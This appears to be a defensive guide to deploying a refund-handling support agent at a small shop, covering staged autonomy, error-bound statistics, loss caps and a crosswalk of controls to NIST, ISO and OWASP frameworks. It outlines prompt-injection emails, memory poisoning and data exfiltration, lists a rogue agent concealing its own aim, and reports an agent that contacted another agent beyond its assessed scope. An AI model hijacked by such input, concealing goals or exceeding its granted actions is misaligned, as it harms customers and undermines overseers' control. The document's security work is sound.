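The last of the four profiles, for agents used in attack tests, is a separate case rather than a further stage of access. NVIDIA says these agents should rarely get access to live systems, and that any access they do get should be narrower than an ordinary agent's. The table does not clearly cover an agent that reads live data without changing it. The shop should apply the Production controls to such an agent, because a leak does the same harm whether or not the agent can edit the record.

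### Control maturity and agent autonomy

People use "stage" to mean either how mature an organisation's controls are or how much a particular agent may do. Anthropic's tiers describe maturity, while the Five Eyes phases describe the agent's access and autonomy. NVIDIA's profiles connect the two by listing the controls each kind of work needs.

An organisation can have mature controls and give its agents little autonomy, or the reverse. A bank with excellent controls may allow its agent only to draft letters, while a start-up with almost none may let an agent administer its live database. Mature controls don't justify giving every agent more autonomy. They limit the damage from a bad refund decision, but they provide no evidence that the agent makes good ones.

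Resilient Cyber distinguishes least privilege from "least agency", which means giving an agent the minimum autonomy as well as the minimum access. For example, an agent that needs to look up orders can have a fixed query with one blank to fill in, instead of permission to write its own database commands. It also warns that most organisations are still at an early stage of zero trust for their human users. These organisations should probably promote agents slowly, whatever tier they hope to reach.

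### Four stages for the support agent

In the rest of the shop's plan, a stage is a defined level of access and autonomy. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes advice from Amazon's cloud business, which interviewed 154 executives. The advice is to start with human approval, expand autonomy once the agent proves reliable, and keep the option to narrow it again. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) offers an open specification with a similar purpose.

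For the shop, a serious error is a reply that reveals another customer's data or states the wrong refund.

| | 1. Test data only | 2. Read and draft | 3. Capped refunds with approval | 4. Capped refunds without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Invented customers and a test inbox | 50 live tickets a day; reads one order per ticket and saves a draft | All tickets; sends replies and proposes refunds of up to £20 | As in stage 3, but pays refunds of up to £20 itself, within £200 a day |
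| Required controls | Sandbox, restricted network, no live credentials | Add tokens for single orders, hidden fields, provider terms and logs; an employee sends each reply | Add fixed recipients, alarms and an off switch; an employee approves each refund | Add limits in the payment tool, delayed payment and a daily check of the queue |
| Owner | Employee who runs the server | Senior support employee | Senior support employee | Manager |
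| Evidence for promotion | 300 scripted tickets without a serious error, and every forbidden request blocked | 1,000 drafts without a serious error, and a successful drill | 300 refund proposals without a wrong customer or amount, and another drill | No higher stage; the manager must renew this one every three months |
| Trigger for moving back | Live data in the test system: switch off | The agent obtains another customer's record: stage 1 | A reply reveals another customer's data: stage 1. Two wrong refund proposals in a week: stage 2 | A payment breaks a limit: stage 1. Weekly refunds reach twice their usual total: stage 3 |

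Stage 2 covers only 50 tickets a day so that staff have time to read each draft properly. Anthropic similarly enables its own agents for a small group, watches the logs and then expands access, according to Clinton (2026) in *Zero risk isn't the job*. Stage 3 adds two abilities, sending replies and proposing refunds. The shop should turn on sending first and the refund tool two weeks later, because otherwise staff may not be able to tell which change caused a problem.

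Demoting the agent should be much easier than promoting it. Only the manager can approve a promotion, but any employee can demote the agent by changing one setting, because the shop stores each stage in the gateway as a list of permitted tools. The gateway can also demote it automatically when an alarm meets one of the conditions in the table. NVIDIA recommends letting warning signs such as anomaly scores reduce an agent's authority but never increase it.

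Evidence from one stage doesn't fully carry over to the next. ASD's ACSC recommends testing agents at different levels of autonomy, because their performance and risks change with the tools and access they have. At stage 3 a fraudster has to deceive both the agent and an employee, so a clean record there may partly reflect the employee's judgement.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the agent makes a serious error on each ticket with probability *p*, independently of the other tickets. Its chance of completing *n* tickets without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

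**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

The 3/*n* rule used earlier for the redaction filter comes from this, since −ln 0.05 is 2.996. After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, so an agent that fails one ticket in 100 would still have about a 5% chance of passing the test.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on the harm each error would cause. If the agent handles ten refunds a day, a 1% error rate means one wrong refund every ten days, costing at most £20. If it revealed another customer's data in 1% of 500 daily tickets, it would expose five customers a day. Reducing the upper bound for leaks to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean tickets, or 60 days at full volume. The shop therefore relies on the one-order token to prevent leaks and uses the trials mainly to check the quality of the agent's work.

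Staff also have to notice the errors. If they catch a share *d* of them, the upper bound becomes about 3/(*dn*). After 1,000 apparently clean drafts, the bound is 0.3% if reviewers catch every error and 0.6% if they catch half. In Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts, people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate the bound would be 2.2%. The shop can estimate *d* by adding a few drafts with deliberate mistakes and counting how many the staff catch.

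A test that allows no errors can also fail a good agent. One that makes a serious error once in 1,000 tickets would fail the stage 2 trial about 63% of the time. The shop could instead check about 1,600 drafts and allow one error, which gives roughly the same upper bound on the error rate, 0.3%. But if staff change the agent after the error, they have to start counting again.

### Why attackers break the calculation

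The formula assumes that the trials resemble a random sample of the tickets the agent will handle later. Attackers choose what to send, so 300 ordinary emails about late parcels provide almost no information about how the agent will handle an email written to deceive it. Attackers can also learn from each refusal and change the next attempt. Once an email works, they can send it again, so one failure makes another much more likely.

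Repeated attempts would be a problem even if they were independent. If each malicious email had a 1% chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In its announcement, Anthropic warns of attacks that succeed "through persistence rather than exploitation".

Adding attack emails to the trials helps, but 300 versions of the same trick mostly test the same weakness. ASD's ACSC also warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation and small changes in wording can alter the results. The shop should use 3/*n* for ordinary mistakes, but for attacks it should assume that one will eventually succeed and calculate how much it could cost.

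### How much a capped agent could lose

For an agent that makes payments, a simple limit is

**maximum loss = actions per hour × cap per action × hours to stop**

Suppose a retailer's agent can pay 20 refunds an hour of up to €50 each, and staff need four hours to notice a problem and stop it. The retailer could lose up to 20 × €50 × 4 = €4,000. Halving the hourly limit, the maximum refund or the response time would halve that potential loss.

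The result is reliable only if the numbers used to calculate it are. The 20 refunds an hour must be a limit enforced in the payment tool, not a normal day's average, which an attacker can easily exceed. The four hours must be counted from the first false refund, not from the alarm, and must also hold at night and on weekends.

At the shop, 20 refunds an hour of £20 each would cost £1,600 in four hours, but the daily limit stops the agent at £200. If an attack began on Friday evening and nobody worked until Monday, the shop could still lose £400 before anyone checked the queue, because the refunds from Friday and Saturday would each go out at ten the next morning. Paying refunds only on working days would give staff a chance to cancel them all.

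An attack that nobody notices can cost much more. Clinton cites research by the Ponemon Institute, which found that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain incidents involving insiders. Over that time, the shop's daily limit would allow £13,400 in false refunds. The weekly total in the table should reveal a large fraud sooner, though an attacker who took £5 a day might stay hidden.

This calculation covers only money paid through the refund tool. It doesn't apply to a leaked address or a misleading reply.

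### Inventories, owners and risk acceptance

An organisation needs to know which agents it has before it can assign them stages. Valenzuela (2026) says in *Zero Trust for AI Agents* that most organisations can't count their non-human identities, such as service accounts, and begins a security checklist with an inventory. OpenAI recommends listing both trial and live agents and recording each one's owner, purpose, data, systems and permitted actions. The shop would add each agent's current stage and next review date. Its list has two entries, the support agent and the staff assistant that searches the shared drive.

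The owner should be a named person, so that someone is responsible for noticing a missed weekly check. Someone else should accept the risk. ASD's ACSC wants policies to define who is legally accountable and who owns the risk, and Clinton stresses that only people with the authority to accept risk should do so. At stage 3 the senior support employee runs the agent and proposes the promotion to stage 4. The manager signs a short statement, which expires after three months, that the shop could lose £200 a day in false refunds and that some incorrect replies will reach customers. At stage 4 the manager both owns the agent and accepts the risk, so the employee who runs the server should check the evidence before each renewal.

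Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) reports that top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls. Writing down in advance the conditions for giving an AI system more access or autonomy makes it harder for an enthusiastic manager to skip them.

Large organisations need a quicker way to sort requests. Markovic describes a classification tree at the Brazilian bank Bradesco that groups projects by whether they use personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination has a risk level and a set of controls. A bank can then approve simple projects quickly and spend more time on the difficult ones.

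### Exceptions, training and new reviews

Suppose the shop recalls a £35 lamp and owes refunds to 300 customers in one week. Under the £20 cap, every refund would go to an employee. The manager could raise the cap to £35 until Friday evening for orders that contain the lamp, with one refund per lamp and a separate daily limit of £2,500. The payment tool would then restore the old limits automatically. OpenAI prefers temporary permissions like this to permanent ones. It also recommends telling staff which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception, since an unexplained refusal encourages them to find a way around the limit.

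Employees need training for their part in these arrangements. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) cites a survey of 1,020 employees in which 19% had received comprehensive AI training and 21% had clear guidelines for their own role. At the shop, support staff should practise judging refund requests and moving the agent back a stage. They can use the drafts with deliberate mistakes for this.

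An approved agent needs another review when its tools, data, autonomy or execution environment changes. A new model should also trigger one, as Clinton's account of an agent at Anthropic shows. The agent helped staff respond to technical incidents and could read logs, post in Slack and draft documents. Anthropic had judged that at worst it might post mildly sensitive log lines in a restricted channel.

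In November 2025 Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before the responsible employee arrived. It then messaged another agent, which could write code, on Slack to ask for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, and Anthropic has since made this kind of cooperation routine.

Clinton concludes that organisations should limit access and actions rather than rely on what they think a model can't do. The original assessment also treated Slack only as a place to post messages, although a message there could trigger another agent. An inventory should therefore record which agents can contact each other. If the shop changes the support agent's model at stage 4, it should repeat the scripted tickets and return the agent to stage 3 for at least two weeks.

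### Refusal and unapproved tools

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, argues that excessive caution is also risky, because if the security team refuses a request, employees may use an agent anyway, leaving the company with no logs of its activity and usually no way to switch it off. OpenAI likewise warns that too much friction can push people towards less controlled tools. Both companies sell agents, so they benefit when customers adopt them. The Five Eyes agencies have no such interest, but they also aren't harmed when a company falls behind its competitors.

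Surveys show that unapproved AI use is common. In one of the largest, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025), nearly half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, according to TechInformed. In UK research by Microsoft, 71% of employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work and 51% did so every week (ITPro, *Microsoft says 71% of workers have used unapproved AI tools at work*). Hale (2026) reports in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* that half of workers use unapproved tools monthly. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools.

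These surveys don't show that refusals cause unapproved use. In the survey of 1,020 employees, 76% used AI tools they had found themselves, and 41% said their employer had given them no tools, training or guidance. Many of them may never have asked for anything. The result is better evidence for offering staff a good approved tool than for approving every request.

There is also much less evidence about agents than about chatbots. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* says 29% of employees have used unapproved agents for work, but the figure comes from a survey of 1,725 data security leaders, so it does not directly measure what employees do.

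An employee can open a chatbot in a minute, but can't let an agent pay refunds without a company credential. Clinton's argument is therefore strong for tools that summarise and draft, which staff can easily get elsewhere. For stage 4, the agencies' caution is more convincing. If the manager refuses automatic refunds, a support worker might paste a complaint into a personal ChatGPT account, but is unlikely to build a secret refund agent.

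The two sides agree on how to begin. Clinton also recommends narrow access, close monitoring and gradual expansion, and says that approving agents without controls causes incidents. The two sides differ mainly on how soon an organisation should go beyond low-risk work.

Slow decisions can have the same effect as refusals. Markovic reports that some companies in Amazon's interviews took a month to approve two-week experiments, and that some teams stopped asking. A manager can reduce this problem by refusing a particular stage instead of the whole idea and explaining what evidence would change the answer.

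The shop gives all eight employees a business chat account and bans them from putting customer data into personal ones. It asks staff which other tools they already use, promises not to punish anyone who answers honestly, and adds any agents it finds to the inventory. The manager answers new requests within two working days.

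## Mapping the controls onto common security frameworks

Suppose a hotel chain wants to order 2,000 wine glasses from the shop, but first asks in a security questionnaire whether the shop follows ISO/IEC 27001 or the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. None of the questions mention AI agents. To answer, the manager needs to know which parts of those documents correspond to the sandbox, the one-order token and the other controls. Security staff call a table of these correspondences a mapping, or crosswalk.

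### Four kinds of document

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of safeguards, called controls, that an organisation can choose from. It sorts them into 20 families, such as access control (AC) and system and communications protection (SC). A number in brackets marks an enhancement to a control. For example, SC-7 deals with network boundaries, and SC-7(5) adds a default-deny rule. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0 is shorter and describes outcomes, such as tested backups, without prescribing how to achieve them.

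A management-system standard covers how an organisation assesses risks, assigns responsibility and checks its own work. The best known, ISO/IEC 27001, also contains a catalogue of controls, Annex A, which has 93 controls in the 2022 edition.

Threat lists start from what can go wrong. Laws impose duties whether or not an organisation has adopted a framework, and often don't specify how to meet them.

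The main threat list for agents is OWASP's. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce its ten entries and link most of them to real incidents, including EchoLeak for the first. At the shop, the entries would look like this:

| Entry | Example at the shop |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An email gives the agent a new aim |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses the mail tool to send out private data |
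| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent reads a stranger's order with the shop's own password |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The broker installs a malicious version of LiteLLM |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | An email influences what a refund script does |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | The agent saves a false refund rule and applies it later |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | None yet, because the shop's two agents don't communicate |
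| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One wrong delivery record leads to a series of wrong refunds |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing explanation persuades an employee to approve a false claim |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent pursues an aim of its own and conceals it |

### What a mapping shows

In its CSF 2.0 glossary, NIST (2024) says a mapping "indicates a relationship" between an outcome and another document. A mapping shows that an organisation has something in place for each requirement, but not that it works. If an employee opens a firewall to install an update and forgets to close it, the firewall still maps to SC-7.

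A control may also only partly match the outcome it is mapped to. Open Security Architecture's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*, an unofficial crosswalk, links AC-4, the control on information flow, to four CSF outcomes. One of them, ID.AM-03, requires an up-to-date record of authorised network traffic and data flows. A company could keep that record without restricting where its agent sends data.

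Published mappings contain mistakes too. The same crosswalk describes CSF 2.0 as having five functions, but it has six, because NIST added Govern. *Secure Agentic AI Frameworks*, by Aurelius and Vitruvius on the same website, maps 33 SP 800-53 controls to agents but gets several OWASP numbers wrong. It calls ASI-04 "Cascading Hallucination" and ASI-10 "Cross-Agent Trust Exploitation", and cites an ASI-11, which doesn't exist. Much of its security advice is sound, but anyone who copied its OWASP numbers into an audit file would cite the wrong risks.

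Old versions of the frameworks cause similar problems. ND-ISAC's *NIST SP 800-53* uses the previous revision's wording for SC-7. NIST's current catalogue still lists SI-7(11), on confined environments, in its contents, although NIST has moved that enhancement to CM-7(6). Gaps in the CSF's numbering, however, are deliberate. For example, PR.DS-10 follows PR.DS-02 because NIST moved the outcomes in between.

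### The crosswalk

This table lists only the closest matches in CSF 2.0, SP 800-53 Revision 5, Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and OWASP's December 2025 list.

| Control | CSF 2.0 | SP 800-53 | ISO/IEC 27001 Annex A | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | PR.IR-01 protected networks and environments | SC-39 process isolation; CM-7(6) confined environments | 8.27 secure architecture | ASI05 |
| Egress | ID.AM-03 recorded data flows; PR.IR-01 | SC-7(5) deny by default; AC-4 information flow | 8.12 data leakage prevention; 8.20 network security | ASI01, ASI02 |
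| Secrets | PR.AA-01 managed credentials | IA-5 authenticator management | 5.17 authentication information | ASI03 |
| Identity | PR.AA-03 authentication; PR.AA-05 permissions | IA-9 service authentication; AC-3 access enforcement; AC-6 least privilege | 5.16 identity management; 5.18 access rights | ASI03 |
| Tool limits and approval | PR.AA-05 | AC-6; CM-7 least functionality | 5.3 segregation of duties; 5.15 access control | ASI02, ASI09 |
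| Data access | ID.AM-07 data inventories; PR.DS-10 data in use | AC-3; AC-16 security attributes | 5.13 labelling; 8.3 information access restriction; 8.11 data masking | ASI03, ASI06 |
| Provider terms | GV.OC-03 legal duties; GV.SC-05 supplier contracts | SA-9 external services | 5.20 supplier agreements; 5.34 privacy | None |
| Provider checks | GV.SC-06 due diligence; GV.SC-07 supplier monitoring; ID.RA-09 authenticity | SR-6 supplier reviews; SI-7 integrity | 5.21 supply chain; 5.22 supplier monitoring | ASI04 |
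| Logging and response | PR.PS-04 logs; DE.AE-03 combined sources; RS.MI-01 containment | AU-3 record content; AU-9 log protection; SI-4 monitoring; IR-4 incident handling | 5.26 incident response; 8.15 logging; 8.16 monitoring | ASI08, ASI10 |
| Staged release | GV.RM-02 risk appetite; ID.RA-07 managed changes | CA-6 authorisation; CM-4 impact analyses | 8.29 acceptance testing; 8.32 change management | ASI10 |

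Some of these matches are weak. SC-39 requires a separate execution domain for each process, which any modern operating system provides. An auditor could therefore accept a refund script that runs beside the harness and can read the harness's password file. Annex A has no control specifically for sandboxes. OWASP's list has no entry for a provider that keeps prompts under its own terms, because nothing has gone wrong with the agent.

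Staged release also has no exact counterpart. The closest is the principle of least agency, mentioned in the previous section. According to the security company Aikido, OWASP uses this principle too. However, it applies to OWASP's whole list and is not a numbered item in it.

### Three SP 800-53 controls at the shop

The shop does not have to follow SP 800-53, which is mandatory mainly for US federal agencies. But the hotel chain could send an auditor who uses it to check least privilege and the egress row of the table.

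SC-7 requires an organisation to control communications at the edge of its system and at important points inside it. The shop's boundary includes two servers, so the auditor has to check the firewall rules for both.

AC-4 governs where information may travel, which STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* distinguishes from who may access it. For example, the agent may read order 5521 but may not send its details to a stranger. NIST leaves a blank in AC-4 for the organisation's own policy. The shop could fill it in with: "Order details may leave our servers only to go to the provider's model API, through our business account, or to the address on the customer's own account."

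AC-6 requires least privilege. Dispel's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 Controls* summarises it as applying to processes as well as users, so it covers the agent.

NIST's companion guide, SP 800-53A, gives assessors three methods: examining records, interviewing staff and testing the system. The auditor might look for the following:

| Control | Records that count as evidence | Test | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|
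| SC-7 and SC-7(5) | Firewall rules exported from the cloud company during the audit, and approvals for each change that year | Each server tries to contact an unlisted website, fails, and leaves a log entry | A network diagram |
| AC-4 | The written policy, and the gateway rule that fills in the recipient | A reply request with a second recipient, and a model request with another account's key, both fail | An instruction in the system prompt |
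| AC-6 | Permissions exported from the database, and the latest access review | A token for order 5521 fails to open order 5522 | A list of job roles |

The interviews matter because records can be misleading. If the employee who runs the server can't explain why a destination is on the allowlist, nobody has reviewed it properly, even if a form records a review.

One successful test is good evidence that a firewall rule or other enforced control works, but not that an instruction in the system prompt does. Aurelius and Vitruvius note that agents behave differently on every run, so a single pass or fail proves little. By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 refusals in a row.

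The auditor may also suggest SC-7(10), which requires an organisation to prevent data from leaving improperly and to test its protections regularly. NIST doesn't include it in its moderate baseline, the set of controls it recommends where a failure could do serious harm. The shop's drill, in which an email asks for another customer's order, already covers much of the testing.

The agent could quote a customer the wrong refund even if all three controls pass, because none of them checks whether its replies are correct.

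### What five other frameworks add

ISO/IEC 42001 extends the management-system approach to AI. Its main addition is an assessment of how an AI system affects people and society, not just the organisation. For the shop, this would include what happens to a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses a refund, which the security controls in the crosswalk do not address. The standard's Annex A also covers an AI system's intended use, its event logs and the division of responsibility between suppliers and customers.

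MITRE ATLAS is a public collection of attack techniques against AI systems, modelled on an older collection for ordinary computer attacks. It lists prompt injection as AML.T0051. OWASP's ten broad entries suit a manager deciding which risks to worry about, while ATLAS is more useful to the employee who writes a security drill. They can combine its techniques into a sequence, such as planting an instruction, getting the agent to call a tool and sending data out, then check which step the organisation would detect.

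NIST's zero-trust architecture, SP 800-207, separates the component that decides whether to allow a request from the one that enforces the decision. At the shop, the authorisation server makes most of the decision when it issues a token, and the database tool enforces it. Applying the architecture helps to find routes with no enforcement point, such as a script that can reach the database directly.

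ETSI EN 304 223 is a voluntary European standard for the security of AI models and systems, based on a UK government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to retirement, and it distinguishes between developers, the organisations that operate systems, and those that control the data. The last stage is easy to forget. When the shop retires its agent, it should revoke the agent's certificate and delete the index, the ticket records and any test data containing real emails.

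The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix lists 243 control objectives in 18 areas and shows which parties are responsible for each, such as the cloud company, the model provider or the customer. This would help the shop find tasks that it and its provider each assume the other is doing. But 243 objectives are a lot for eight employees, so the shop would do better to use the matrix when reviewing a supplier's answers than to adopt all of it.

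### NIST's AI documents and their status

NIST is adapting both the CSF and SP 800-53 to AI, but has finished neither. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", so NIST renamed its control overlays from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project still isn't limited to superhuman systems, and earlier documents keep their old titles.

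| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile, now Cyber SI Profile (IR 8596) | Applies CSF 2.0 to AI | Preliminary draft of December 2025; NIST was still reviewing comments in mid-November 2026 |
| COSIS overlays (planned as IR 8605 and 8605A to D) | Adapt SP 800-53 to AI | Concept paper and a partial outline; the project page listed no full draft on 20 October 2026 |
| Adversarial Machine Learning (SP 2400-102e2026) | Names and classifies attacks on agents | Initial public draft, open for comments until 18 December 2026 |
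| Workshop on SI Incident Management (IR 8621) | Reports problems in handling AI incidents | Final, but a workshop report, not a set of controls |

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. The shop would mainly need the first part, though the third matters even to a company that uses no AI. NIST planned to publish the next version, an initial public draft, in 2026. Its *Cyber AI Profile* project page lists working sessions in April and May but no new draft.

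An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53 and adapts them to a particular kind of system. NIST's overlay project covers five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST (2026) planned to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027, according to the outline it released for a January workshop. It has apparently missed the June date. The volume on agents comes last in the planned order, so an organisation deploying an agent now shouldn't wait for it.

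The outline also assumes that readers have already implemented the moderate baseline, which contains nearly 300 controls and enhancements. That is realistic for a government department, but not for the shop. However, NIST makes the overlays voluntary and lets organisations use only the suggestions they find useful.

### Security duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, unlike these frameworks. Its main security duties apply to companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models and to those that supply or use "high-risk" AI systems.

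| Who | Main security duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure, test for serious risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of high-risk systems (Article 15) | Make the system resistant to outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
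| Organisations that use high-risk systems (Article 26) | Follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months | The same two dates |

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them. An organisation that may be affected should check the current consolidated text of the Act for the dates.

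A shop's support agent that answers emails about broken glasses is not normally high-risk under the EU AI Act. If the shop used the same model to rank job applicants, that system would be high-risk, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The Act can also apply to a company outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output. An organisation that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or changes it substantially, can take on the provider's duties.

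For the support agent, the binding security duty comes from data-protection law, which requires security appropriate to the risk. The law doesn't specify a sandbox or a token limited to one order, but after a breach the shop may have to explain why its measures were adequate. The crosswalk could help organise that explanation, though the evidence in the auditor's table would matter more.

### Where the mapping fails

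Aurelius and Vitruvius map prompt injection to SI-10, which requires an organisation to check that inputs are valid. This works for inputs with a fixed format, such as a four-digit order number, but an email has no such format, and a malicious one can be valid English. The enhancement SI-10(6) addresses injection directly, but NIST's remedy is to separate data from commands, which David C argues language models can't do.

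The January outline has a similar weakness. In its notes on SI-3(8), NIST recommends checking inputs for system commands, much as software detects SQL injection. That may catch a command aimed at the operating system, but not a request in ordinary language to include the last ten orders in a reply. The outline is about predictive AI, so NIST may treat agents differently. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks, which focuses on agents and should at least give later guidance a consistent vocabulary.

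An organisation can satisfy SI-10 with a filter that attackers defeat most of the time. It should therefore record prompt injection as a risk that remains after filtering, and list AC-4 and AC-6 as the controls that limit the damage.

**Delegated authority.** AC-6 covers a process acting for a user, but it doesn't require the process to have only that user's rights. The support agent has to answer questions about any customer's order, so an auditor could decide that it needs access to all 40,000 customers' records and pass the control, even though the agent is still a confused deputy. To detect this, the auditor has to check whose rights each request uses and test whether one customer can get another's records through the agent.

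Approval has the same problem. The dual authorisation enhancement, AC-3(2), requires two authorised people to approve an action. If an agent proposes a refund and one employee approves it, the log may appear to show two decisions, but the requirement isn't met because the agent is not a person. Aurelius and Vitruvius propose some more useful rules, such as never giving an agent more permissions than the agent that started it, and logging every handover between them. These rules are their interpretation of the controls, so an auditor working from NIST's text might not check for them.

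Change control depends on somebody knowing when a system has changed. CM-4 requires an organisation to analyse a change before making it, but a hosted model's provider can alter the filters around the model without telling the customer. An agent can also behave differently because it has received a new kind of email. In both cases, the shop's configuration records would show no change.

NIST partly recognises this in the outline, where it warns that small configuration changes can greatly alter a model's behaviour. In June, NIST (2026) also announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI. NIST says the proof supports a security model based on continuous monitoring and updates. The proof doesn't establish how often the shop should test. The shop's monthly run of 200 past emails applies the same idea in practice, whereas an annual audit could easily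 miss a change that lasted six weeks. The closest control is CA-7, on continuous monitoring.

### Existing frameworks or AI-specific ones

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* argues for starting with existing controls because AI systems run on ordinary computers and networks, many organisations already use SP 800-53, and their staff know how to assess it. The incidents described earlier support this view, since two CSF outcomes that don't mention AI apply to them. GV.SC-10 covers what happens after a supplier relationship ends, when Zscaler still had a working Drift token. PR.DS-11 requires organisations to protect and test their backups, which would have helped PocketOS.

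The opposing argument is that an organisation using general controls can pass an audit without noticing what is new. An auditor who has never heard of memory poisoning won't ask where an agent's saved notes come from. PR.DS-10, on protecting data in use, is unlikely to prompt that question, but OWASP's ASI06 does. Incident response has gaps too. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 400 people, which identified updating SP 800-61, the agency's general guide to incident response, as future work. The meeting also identified a need to clarify who does what when an incident involves a model's developer, the organisation deploying it and its users.

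New frameworks overlap, change quickly and can take time away from practical work such as fixing the firewall. Answering four questionnaires about the same access token makes an organisation no safer than answering one.

The two positions are closer than they appear, because NIST's AI documents mostly reuse its existing ones. Megas and colleagues don't intend their profile to replace other frameworks. In the overlay outline, NIST adds explanations to all 11 sample controls and suggests a testing schedule for one, but it doesn't change the basic requirement of any. It does ask readers whether SP 800-53 needs new controls.

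So far, most of the work has explained how existing requirements apply to AI. This may not be enough for agents, because explanatory text can't add a rule that AC-6 lacks, such as limiting an agent to the rights of the person it acts for. The planned volume on agents will be a better test of whether SP 800-53 can cover them without new controls.

For now, an organisation that already uses SP 800-53 or ISO/IEC 27001 should keep that framework as its main record and check it against OWASP's ten entries for gaps. The shop uses neither, so it can start with the OWASP list and use the crosswalk to answer the hotel chain. It should answer "partly" where a control covers only the support agent. It should not claim to follow ISO/IEC 27001 just because it can match ten controls to Annex A.
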